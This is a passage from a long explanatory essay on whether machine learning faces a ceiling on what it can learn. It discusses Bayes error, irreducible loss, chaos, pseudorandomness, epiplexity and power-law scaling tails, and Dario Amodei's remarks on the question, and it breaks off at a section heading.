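# Is There a Ceiling on What Machine Learning Can Learn from the Real World?

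## What a ceiling on learning would be

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs extract patterns from examples and use them to predict, classify or act in new cases. Its results have improved for more than a decade as engineers used more data, larger models and more computing power. The improvement could still have a limit in principle, because some outcomes may be impossible for any person or program to predict well from the available information. A ceiling is the best possible score on such outcomes, which falls short of perfect. Evidence about ceilings comes from mathematics, the training curves of existing systems, comparisons with people, and the records of fields such as speech recognition and weather forecasting.

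Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what the ceiling was: how complicated is the real world, and how much is there to learn? Amodei answered that he didn't think anyone knew (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His "strong instinct" was that there was no ceiling below the human level. He reasoned that people understand the patterns in question, so larger models and better training methods should get at least as far as people have. He guessed that how much further they could get would depend on the domain.

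Biology was his example of a distant ceiling. Whole university departments study the immune system or metabolic pathways, but each researcher understands only a tiny part, and they struggle to combine what they know. He was less hopeful about materials in the physical world and about conflicts between people, where there may be "only so well you can do". His example of a near ceiling was speech recognition, since one person can hear another's speech only so clearly. He said of where any of these ceilings lie that "we'll only find out when we build these systems."

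Amodei sells AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the ceiling being high, though he presented these claims as instinct and guesswork. His strongest argument is that the ceiling for a given set of inputs can't be lower than the score people already reach from them. His biology argument is weaker. Researchers' difficulty combining their knowledge shows that one person can only hold so much of it, but not that the measurements biologists already have contain the answers.

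Amodei had partly conceded this a month earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He described molecular data he had once collected as noisy and full of gaps. But he argued that a capable AI would design experiments and invent instruments to get better data, as well as analyze existing data.

The same essay asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. (An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots.) Amodei lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

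- The outside world runs at its own speed, and cells take as long to grow as they take.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems have an intrinsic complexity, chaotic or otherwise unpredictable, that even the most powerful AI could not untangle much better than people or computers do today.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many actions.
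- Physical laws forbid some things outright, such as travel faster than light.

He adds that several of these limits weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to build a bigger accelerator or reform the trial system. Only intrinsic complexity is clearly a ceiling on what anyone can learn. The others mix limits on learning with limits on doing, and separating the two requires some definitions.

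### Bayes error, entropy and loss

A ceiling is the best score that any system, however built or trained, could reach on a stated task with stated inputs. For tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, statisticians usually work with the lowest possible error rate instead. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines the Bayes error of a yes-or-no task as the lowest error rate that any rule from inputs to answers can achieve. Suppose 70% of patients with the same test results have a disease. The best rule predicts disease for all of them and is wrong for 30%. In general, if the probability of "yes" given the input x is η(x), the best rule picks the more likely answer and is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs, and the ceiling on accuracy is one minus the Bayes error.

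Lecture slides from the University of Arizona give the usual reasons why the Bayes error is above zero: the inputs leave something out, a sensor fails or someone mistypes a value, or the question has no single correct answer. The slides also list the learning algorithm's built-in biases. These don't belong under the definition above, because they are a fault of the learner rather than a fact about the world, and a different algorithm could lack them.

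Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard formula, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. Machine learning papers often use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

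A language model's loss is measured on the same scale. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss on the piece that actually follows is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave that piece. If that probability was one in eight, the loss is 3 bits. The model's overall loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text. Lowering it is the only aim of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

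Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. Expected loss is the sum of the entropy of the text given what came before and an excess that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The entropy part is the irreducible loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that it is a property of the data, not of the model. Measured loss is a single number, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell from it how much is entropy and how much is excess without asking people how predictable the text is.

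One way around the problem is to fit a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics problems. They found that loss followed a scaling law, a formula with a constant plus a term that shrinks steadily as models, data or computing power grow. They interpreted the constant as the irreducible loss, on the stated assumption that a transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) could match the data exactly given unlimited data and then unlimited size and computing power. If there were patterns a transformer could never learn, the constant would also include the loss from missing them.

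### A worked example

Two fair coins, A and B, each show 0 or 1. The correct answer is A XOR B, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. A clerk writes down the answers and gets 5% of them wrong at random. The task is to predict what the clerk wrote.

A system that receives only A scores 50% whatever rule it uses, because the answer is 1 half the time whether A shows 0 or 1. More examples or a larger model would not change this. A system that receives both coins can work out the correct answer every time, but it scores only 95% because it is marked wrong whenever the clerk made a mistake.

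| Inputs | Best accuracy against the clerk's answers | Best accuracy against the correct answers | Entropy of the clerk's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| A and B | 95% | 100% | 0.29 bits |

The ceiling changes from row to row of the table because the inputs change. Across each row, only the scoring changes, and the correct answers stay the same. Adding a log of the clerk's slips as a third input would raise the 95% ceiling to 100%, so the slips are noise only relative to the inputs the system receives. Coins A and B are each useless alone, but together they determine the answer. A researcher who tested candidate inputs one at a time would discard both and conclude that the answer was random.

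Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish uncertainty due to chance, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty due to ignorance, as when someone who speaks no Swahili wonders whether "kichwa" means head or tail. They conclude that the boundary between the two depends on the setting and that new inputs can move it. In their example, two groups of data points overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added.

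More inputs never lower the ceiling, since a system can always ignore them, but they can make a particular case harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of classifiers, gives the example of a property listing whose chance of sale looks close to zero until the property turns out to be a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the chance toward one half. The extra information still helps on average across all listings.

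The same limit can look very different depending on the score. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves. For the two coins, the input reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so this ceiling is 71%, while the ceiling on accuracy for the same task is 95%. Scores for code can also differ, because many different programs meet the same specification. Nobody could predict the exact text a programmer will write, but a system could write its own program that passes every test of whether it works.

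Majumdar also divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that more context could remove and a part that no context could, because the right answer depends on taste. He gives medical diagnosis as an example of the first, since more tests can help, and creative writing as an example of the second. The division is useful, though the diagnosis example assumes that the missing tests exist or could exist.

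### Obstacles that resemble a ceiling

A system can stop improving well short of its ceiling. The standard account in learning theory, which Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, survey for neural networks, starts from the Bayes error and stacks three further errors on top:

error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error occurs when a learner could not express the best rule even with perfect training. Suppose a system receives both coins but can only multiply each by a weight, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. No choice of weights computes XOR. The best such system gets three of the four combinations right, which gives 72.5% accuracy against the clerk's answers. An engineer who had only trained systems of this kind would see scores level off at 72.5% and might well conclude that this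 was the ceiling, when the true ceiling is 22.5 points higher.

Estimation error (Jiao and colleagues call it statistical error) comes from too little data. With only a dozen examples, the clerk's slips can easily hide the pattern. More examples usually fix this, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common assumption that they always do. Some ignorance remains no matter how much data comes from the same source, yet a single sample from another source removes it. If B were 0 in every example collected, the data would fit "the answer is A" just as well as XOR, and more examples like these would never distinguish the two.

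Too little computation first causes optimization error, which means that training stops before it has found the best rule the learner could express. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, added this term to an older two-part account of error. The paper treats examples and computing time as two limits, and the sensible choice of method depends on which is reached first. When time is scarce, a crude method that gets through more examples can beat a careful one that gets through fewer, so a shortage of computation affects the other two kinds of error too. Training can also go wrong. Amodei told Fridman about past problems with numerical stability, in which models seemed to be leveling off until someone found the fix.

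The formula does not include faults in measurement, which distort the score without affecting what the system learns. The clerk's 5% is one such fault. Another arises when one answer is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but has learned nothing, which is why Ushio and colleagues work with scores that give both answers equal weight. Faults can also push a score above the ceiling. If a system scored 99% on a long run of the coin task, the most likely explanation would be that the clerk's answer sheet was in its training data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) recommends checking real test sets for the same problem.

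All of these look alike on a graph, with scores rising and then going flat. Majumdar looked at how closely the top five models' scores cluster on public benchmarks. The scores cluster well below 100% on most writing benchmarks, but near 100% on the mathematics benchmarks that show clustering. He takes the writing result as a sign of ambiguity that no model could remove. That may be right, but leading models have similar designs and training data, and a shared weakness would produce the same pattern.

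A rising curve is no better as evidence that the ceiling is far away. "We don't see anything slowing down," Amodei told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said he still held his old hypothesis about what drives progress, including broad data, long training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. These are all ways to shrink the three removable errors. Success with them shows that those errors were large, but it doesn't show how large the Bayes error is.

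Slow institutions mainly limit what people can do with knowledge once they have it. Fridman suggested that human bureaucracy might be the ceiling in some domains. Amodei agreed and gave the example of clinical trials, where some of the procedure is needless, some of it protects patients, and it is hard to tell which is which. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, argues that institutional and legal constraints are more binding than Amodei thinks and that progress will be slower as a result. Even a laboratory that understood a drug completely could wait years for permission to sell it. Trials can also delay learning, because they produce data that nobody has until they end. A faster trial would deliver the same data sooner, but it wouldn't improve the best prediction anyone could make from them.

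## Limits from randomness, chaos and limited computation

Mathematics gives an exact account of how much loss training can remove. Write X for the input, Y for the answer, P for the true probabilities of each answer given the input, and Q for the probabilities a model assigns. Then

expected loss = H(Y|X) + E[KL(P‖Q)]

H(Y|X), the entropy of the answer given the input, is the irreducible loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) when answers follow P. It measures in bits how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and E averages it over inputs. The formula holds because the loss on an answer, log(1/Q), equals log(1/P) + log(P/Q), and averaging these terms gives the entropy and the divergence.

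Training changes only Q. The entropy term doesn't contain Q, so training can reduce only the divergence.

The clerk's coin answers have an entropy of 0.286 bits given both coins. A model that assigns 80% probability to the correct answer has an expected loss of 0.422 bits, of which 0.136 is divergence. A model that assigns it 99.9% has a higher expected loss, 0.5 bits, because its loss on each slip is almost 10 bits. Training could reduce either model's expected loss to 0.286 bits, but no lower.

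Majumdar builds on this identity in his July 2026 paper. He adds that processing an input cannot create information about the answer that the input lacked, so the limit holds for every architecture and model size. Extra context raises his reliability ceiling by the information it adds, divided by the answer's total entropy. He also derives that loss falls to the entropy as models and data grow without limit, but this claim is weaker than the lower bound because it requires assumptions about how patterns are distributed in the data and how models represent them.

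Another of his results is that if each step has at least a 0.1% chance of an unacceptable error, an output of 1,000 steps stays acceptable at most 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that later steps never undo earlier errors. Majumdar shows that with a checker that corrects mistakes along the way, the chance of an acceptable output falls more slowly as outputs get longer, so the limit applies to one way of producing answers and not to the task itself.

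### Chaos

Entropy can be above zero even when nothing in the world is random. The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

x → 4x(1 − x)

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) involves no chance. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. If a second run starts from 0.300001, the two runs are at 0.0434 and 0.0430 after 10 steps, and at 0.94 and 0.03 after 20.

Substituting x = sin²(θ) shows why, since 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(θ) cos²(θ) = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so a starting error of one in a million fills the whole range after about 20 steps, and one of one in a trillion does so after about 40.

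Better measurement therefore buys time only logarithmically. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds ten steps to the forecast, however good the old instrument was. Forecasting 100 steps ahead would take a starting measurement accurate to about one part in 10³⁰. (The atmosphere is chaotic too, which is why weather forecasts have a horizon.)

In the loss identity, X is the imperfect measurement and Y is the later state. However large the model, H(Y|X) is small at first and grows by roughly one bit per step, until the measurement gives no useful information about where x is.

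Even then, a forecaster can know which values are more likely. Over a long run, x spends about 41% of its time below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a forecaster who knows this beats one who treats all values as equally likely. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested the same idea on the Lorenz system, three chaotic equations from a simplified model of convection. They trained a language model to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead, where one Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The model received the starting state to 10 bits of precision, and the rounding error grows as large as the system's whole range after about 7 Lyapunov times. The model's loss was nearly the same with the starting state as without it, but it did learn the system's butterfly-shaped pattern of likely states.

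Forecasts of the logistic map are limited only by how precisely the forecaster knows the starting value. More computing power wouldn't help, because the formula x = sin²(2ⁿθ) already gives the value at step n directly.

### Pseudorandomness

Conversely, an observer can have all the information needed but be unable to do the computation. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. One generator that Finzi and colleagues describe encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. The seed determines every bit of the output, but no feasible test can tell the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage, where "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to no feasible predictor being able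 to guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, discard those that don't match the first few hundred bits of output, and predict the remaining bits perfectly. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore close to 100%, because it allows for any system, but every feasible system scores about 50%.

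This complicates the claim that divergence can be trained away. A coin-flip model, which gives each bit a probability of one half, has a total loss of a million bits. At most 256 of those are entropy. The other 999,744 or more are divergence, which training could remove in principle but not in practice. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proved that any feasible model that fits the generator's output at least as well as the coin-flip model must be almost identical to it. A scaling law fitted to such data would have a constant term near one bit of loss per bit of data, thousands of times the true entropy.

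Fortnow also describes a case in which a good model exists but training can't find it. Each training example is an encrypted message followed by the original, and all the messages are encrypted with the same key. A model with the key stored in its weights could decrypt every message quickly, but finding the key from the examples would mean breaking the cipher. So a proof that a small, fast model predicts well would not show that anyone could train it.

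These results rest on the unproven assumption that secure generators exist. Such generators require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. One-way functions could not exist if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In late November, Basu and Sabin still described whether P equals NP as an open question in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). In October, Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its models had disproved another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

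It's also unclear how much of the world resembles a cipher. Unlike natural processes, ciphers are designed to hide patterns. Financial markets may be more like ciphers, because traders exploit easily found patterns until they disappear. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) argues that markets are hard to predict because their structure is strategic and computationally difficult, not because every price move is random. On this view, the same prices can be noise to one trader and a usable pattern to another with more computing power. That's plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much hidden structure real prices contain.

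### Epiplexity

Classical information theory gives the million-bit string an entropy of at most 256 bits because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues propose two quantities for an observer with a limited budget. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Score each program by its own length in bits plus its expected loss on the data:

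|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, the part of the data that still looks random to this observer. Its length is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), S_T, the amount of structure the observer has to learn to predict the rest.

| Data | Classical entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
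| Fair coin flips | High | High | Almost none |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | Almost none | Almost none |
| Pseudorandom output | Length of the seed | Almost as high as coin flips | Almost none |
| A deterministic process with complex patterns, given its starting state | None | Medium | High |

More computing power typically lowers the time-bounded entropy of data, because it lets the observer find more patterns. So how random the data are depends on how much computing power the observer has.

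Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The simpler method, prequential coding, treats the final loss as the random part and the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the structure. If loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits to 4 bits over 1,000 items, the area is 2,000 bits. Pure noise gives a flat curve and an area of zero. But the method subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the structure.

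The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student model on data from a teacher model and adds up the divergence between them at each step. It takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method, which usually gives a figure several times larger, though the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a low-compute signal that a model could be trained on directly. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle and leaves out the resources needed to learn it.

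### Three paradoxes and what the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues use these quantities to explain three places where classical theory seems to conflict with what machines do. One is that, in the theory, deterministic calculation can't add information. Yet AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, began with chess rules that fit in a few hundred bytes and ended with tens of millions of parameters and superhuman play. A player with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules alone, but a player with limited power gains something new by working through the consequences of the rules.

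The researchers tested this on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. The models received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 almost at once. On rule 54, their loss kept falling as they used more computing power, and they learned a lot of structure. On rule 30 they made no progress, so the estimated time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and the estimated epiplexity was zero.

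In this test, rule 30's starting row completely determines the final one, so the ceiling is 100%, and an ordinary program reaches it with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates. The paper's description of rule 30's output as "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation" is therefore too strong here. The models probably failed because they had to give the final row directly, without writing down the rows in between. In another experiment, models learned to run rule 30 forward for 8 steps. The flat loss curve for 48 steps, seen alone, would have made a simple calculation look like pure noise.

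The second paradox concerns order. In classical information theory, two facts carry the same total information whichever comes first, but recovering two primes from a large product is much harder than multiplying them. Models reached the lowest possible loss when running the cellular automaton rule 30 forward for 8 steps, but not when running it backward.

The researchers then trained models on chess games in two formats, with the moves either before or after the final board. The models that saw the board first had a harder prediction task and ended with a higher loss, but they learned more structure. After further training, they matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So a model with a higher loss can learn more about the subject, at least when its data come in a harder order.

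The third paradox matters most for AI trained on human writing. If a model that imitates data can at best match the process that produced them, human ability might be its ceiling. Finzi and colleagues reject that premise with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a mystery, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the author could have picked the murderer before writing the clues.

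Researchers hid up to 5 of the 32 starting cells in a 4-step run of the cellular automaton rule 30. Models had to infer the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never had to do. Their loss reached the theoretical minimum, which is consistent with ruling out candidates as the answer emerged, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. In an easier task that hid probabilities instead of cells, models learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence they were given. Imitation therefore doesn't limit a model to the skill of its source, but how far the model can exceed that skill depends on how hard the inference is.

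Finzi and colleagues also measured samples of web text, chess games and small images, and found that structure made up a tiny share of the total information. Text had the most structure, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. This is weak evidence about the ceiling for recognizing images, because most of the randomness was in exact pixel values, which aren't needed to recognize a cat. The models also had at most 160 million parameters, so some of what was measured as random could be structure that a larger model would find.

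### Why general predictors must be complex

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, describes an ideal predictor that quickly learns any sequence a computer program can generate, but no computer can run this predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no short program can come close to matching it.

He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s and gives the predictor unlimited data, time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

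For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor at each position and writing down the opposite of its answer. This program is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip the answer, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also shows that such predictors exist with a complexity of about n.

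Beyond some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, a given system of axioms cannot be used to prove that a particular predictor has this power. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. That fits Amodei's view that people will find the ceilings only by building the systems.

The theorem rules out a simple predictor that can learn every sequence, but it doesn't limit how well complex predictors can perform. Fortnow puts the latest models at about a trillion parameters, so they have plenty of room for complexity. Complex predictors are also needed only for very strange sequences. Legg proves that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which should cover anything a natural process is likely to produce.

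But that small predictor takes exponential time. For predictors that have to run quickly, the flipping trick gives a sequence that is also quick to produce. An opponent in a game or a market who had a copy of the predictor could produce such a sequence.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who devised the numbering of the cellular automaton rules, argued in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* that for many simple systems, the only way to find out what the system does after a million steps is to work through all million steps. He called this computational irreducibility, and rule 30 is one of his best-known examples. Under that rule, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbor is 1 and the cell and its right neighbor are both 0, or if its left neighbor is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1.

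Irreducibility limits how early a prediction can arrive, but not how accurate it can be given enough time and the exact starting state. If a simulation of a physical system runs slower than the system itself, the answer comes after the event.

One objection is that people rarely need every detail. Finzi and colleagues in effect tested this with rule 54, using some models that predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly and others that wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct models did better. The researchers think these models learned to recognize gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, probably by learning the rule itself. So approximate shortcuts can be useful even when exact prediction takes a full simulation.

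I find this objection convincing for rule 54, but the same researchers' models found nothing comparable in rule 30.

Nobody knows in advance which of the two a given real system resembles. Wolfram's claim is also mostly a conjecture. He based it largely on watching simulations, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove none exists.

### What the proofs leave open

These results prove that ceilings exist, but they rarely show where the ceiling is for a real task. It can be calculated for the coins and the logistic map because their mechanisms are known. For a real task, calculating H(Y|X) requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Counting outcomes can estimate them when the same input comes up many times, but patients, sentences and days of weather almost never repeat exactly. Majumdar concedes that his reliability ceiling isn't directly observable.

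A predictor's loss also gives only an upper bound on the entropy. The entropy can still be low when a predictor fails, as the rule 30 models showed.

Nobody can prove from gigabytes of real measurements alone that they contain no further pattern. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular string needs a program longer than a certain length, which depends on the system. Finzi and colleagues say this length is often no more than a few thousand bits, even though almost no long strings can be produced by a short program.

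## Whether the world's patterns run out

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, just before the question about ceilings, Amodei explained why he thought bigger models do better. He compared language to 1/f noise, an electrical fluctuation whose strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. When natural processes act on many scales, he said, they often add up to a smooth distribution like this. Language might be similar. A few patterns are very common, such as the word "the" or the agreement of nouns with verbs. Sentence structure and the themes of paragraphs come next, followed by a long tail of rarer patterns. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb but picks verbs that make no sense, and a slightly larger one writes good sentences but bad paragraphs. If the tail is smooth, each increase in size captures a little more of it, and performance improves smoothly too.

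Amodei called this "pure speculation". His physics example was slightly wrong, because thermal noise in a resistor is about equally strong at all ordinary frequencies, and 1/f noise is a separate effect. The idea about language doesn't depend on the example, but it leaves open whether the tail ever ends.

If the frequencies of the world's patterns had a pure 1/k tail, the patterns would have to run out. With infinitely many patterns, if the k-th most common had a frequency proportional to 1/k for every k, the frequencies would add up to infinity instead of 100%. So either the list of patterns is finite, or the frequencies eventually fall faster than 1/k.

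### An endless tail and a finite stock

Suppose the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−1.5, each case requires exactly one pattern, and a model learns the most common patterns first. The table gives the share of cases the model still can't handle, for an endless list of patterns and for a list of 10,000.

| Patterns learned | Uncovered, endless list | Uncovered, list of 10,000 |
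|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 23.0% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0% |

With an endless list, the curve never stops falling, but each further gain requires learning more patterns. Learning 100 times as many patterns cuts the uncovered share by a factor of ten. The amount of data needed grows even faster, because the 100th pattern turns up once in about 2,600 cases and the 10,000th once in about 2.6 million. With a finite list, the uncovered share reaches zero once every pattern is learned, but for the first few hundred patterns the two columns are hard to tell apart.

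Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the mathematics for a learner that only memorizes. It remembers the right answer for every feature it has met and makes an error only when a new one appears. If feature i has probability θᵢ, the chance of an error after n examples is

error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

With m equally common features, this is about e^(−n/m), so the error is nearly zero after ten examples per feature. With an endless list of features, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^−(α+1), the error falls as n^−β, where β = α/(1 + α). In the example above, α is 0.5 and β is one third, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same two curves for the share of situations a learner hasn't yet mastered, and notes that neural network theorists derived them independently.

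The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters typically shrinks as n^−½ or n^−1, where n is the number of training examples. Neural networks' errors shrink more slowly, with measured exponents smaller than ½ in magnitude. Hutter conjectured that any explanation of this slower rate would need "real-world data of unbounded complexity".

His own experiment shows why that inference is shaky. He took the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once, and calculated the learning curve for a word-classification task. A power law fitted it reasonably well, although the list of words was finite. The error started to fall faster than the power law only with larger samples. Hutter also concedes that his model is "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

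Board games are a clearer case of a finite tail that looks endless. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago have power-law frequencies. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion possible positions, far more than an ordinary training run would visit.

### What reaching the end would look like

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied data generated from a finite number of hidden features, M, whose strengths follow a power law. They trained a model on random mixtures of these features. While the number of training examples, T, and the size of the model, N, are both far below M, loss falls as a power law. Once both pass M, the loss drops abruptly to zero if the answers contain no noise, and otherwise eventually falls in proportion to 1/T.

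In the noisy case, the change speeds up improvement if the original exponent was below 1 and slows it down if the exponent was above 1. Language models have exponents far below 1. If this model is a fair guide, the first sign that language was running out of patterns would be a faster than expected fall in the removable part of the loss. The loss also flattens gradually when the tail of patterns is endless, so flattening doesn't by itself show that patterns are running out, though people tend to read it that way.

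Maloney and colleagues saw no effect of a finite M in the language models of 2022. They suggested looking for one in larger models by fitting this formula:

loss = L₀[(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

Real text makes this difficult. The term with M and the unknown entropy of the text are both constants, so a fitted curve gives only the two combined. A finite stock of patterns would look the same as a slightly lower entropy until models had learned nearly all of them. The two columns in the table above likewise differ by an almost constant 0.6 to 0.8 points. Someone who assumed an endless tail of patterns would therefore extrapolate to an irreducible loss below the true one.

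The length of the tail also depends on the inputs. Maloney and colleagues measured the strengths of the features in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The power law got longer as they included more of those numbers, and they expect sharper photographs to lengthen it further. They got a similar result for the numerical codes that a language model uses to represent text.

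Some learning curves are flat at first and become steep later. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built by a hidden grammar in which each symbol expands into others over several levels. If all the rules are equally common, the learning curve is S-shaped, and its steep part comes at around v·mᴸ examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to expand each, and L the number of levels. With 10 symbols, 5 expansions and 4 levels, that is 6,250 examples. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 would see little progress, even though the learner could master the task with several thousand more.

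### Looking for the tail inside language models

Hutter's features are things to memorize. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to skills and facts, which they call quanta. They propose that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed to predict text follows a power law. If the kth most often needed quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the removable loss left after learning the first n quanta is proportional to n^−α. When a network's size limits how many quanta it can learn, its loss therefore falls as a power law in its size. If it needs a threshold number of examples to learn each quantum, loss also falls as a power law in the amount of data, with the smaller exponent α/(α + 1).

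They first built a task where all this was true by design. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each, the network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but their average loss fell smoothly because it blended hundreds of these sudden gains.

The evidence from real text is thinner. Michaud and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read). For the six smaller models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, while the largest didn't fit the trend. That exponent implies that the quanta have frequencies proportional to k^−1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and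 grouped them by the internal machinery the model seemed to use. Some groups were recognizable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with many other values.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that everything models learn comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, and calls this its riskiest assumption. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump, which could mean that many quanta contribute to each token, or that learning is gradual.

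If the exponent of 1.083 is right and the list of patterns is endless, rare patterns account for a large share of cases. With one pattern per case, as in the earlier example, the 100 most common patterns would leave 65% of cases uncovered, 10,000 would leave 44%, and a trillion would still leave almost 10%.

### Power laws without a tail

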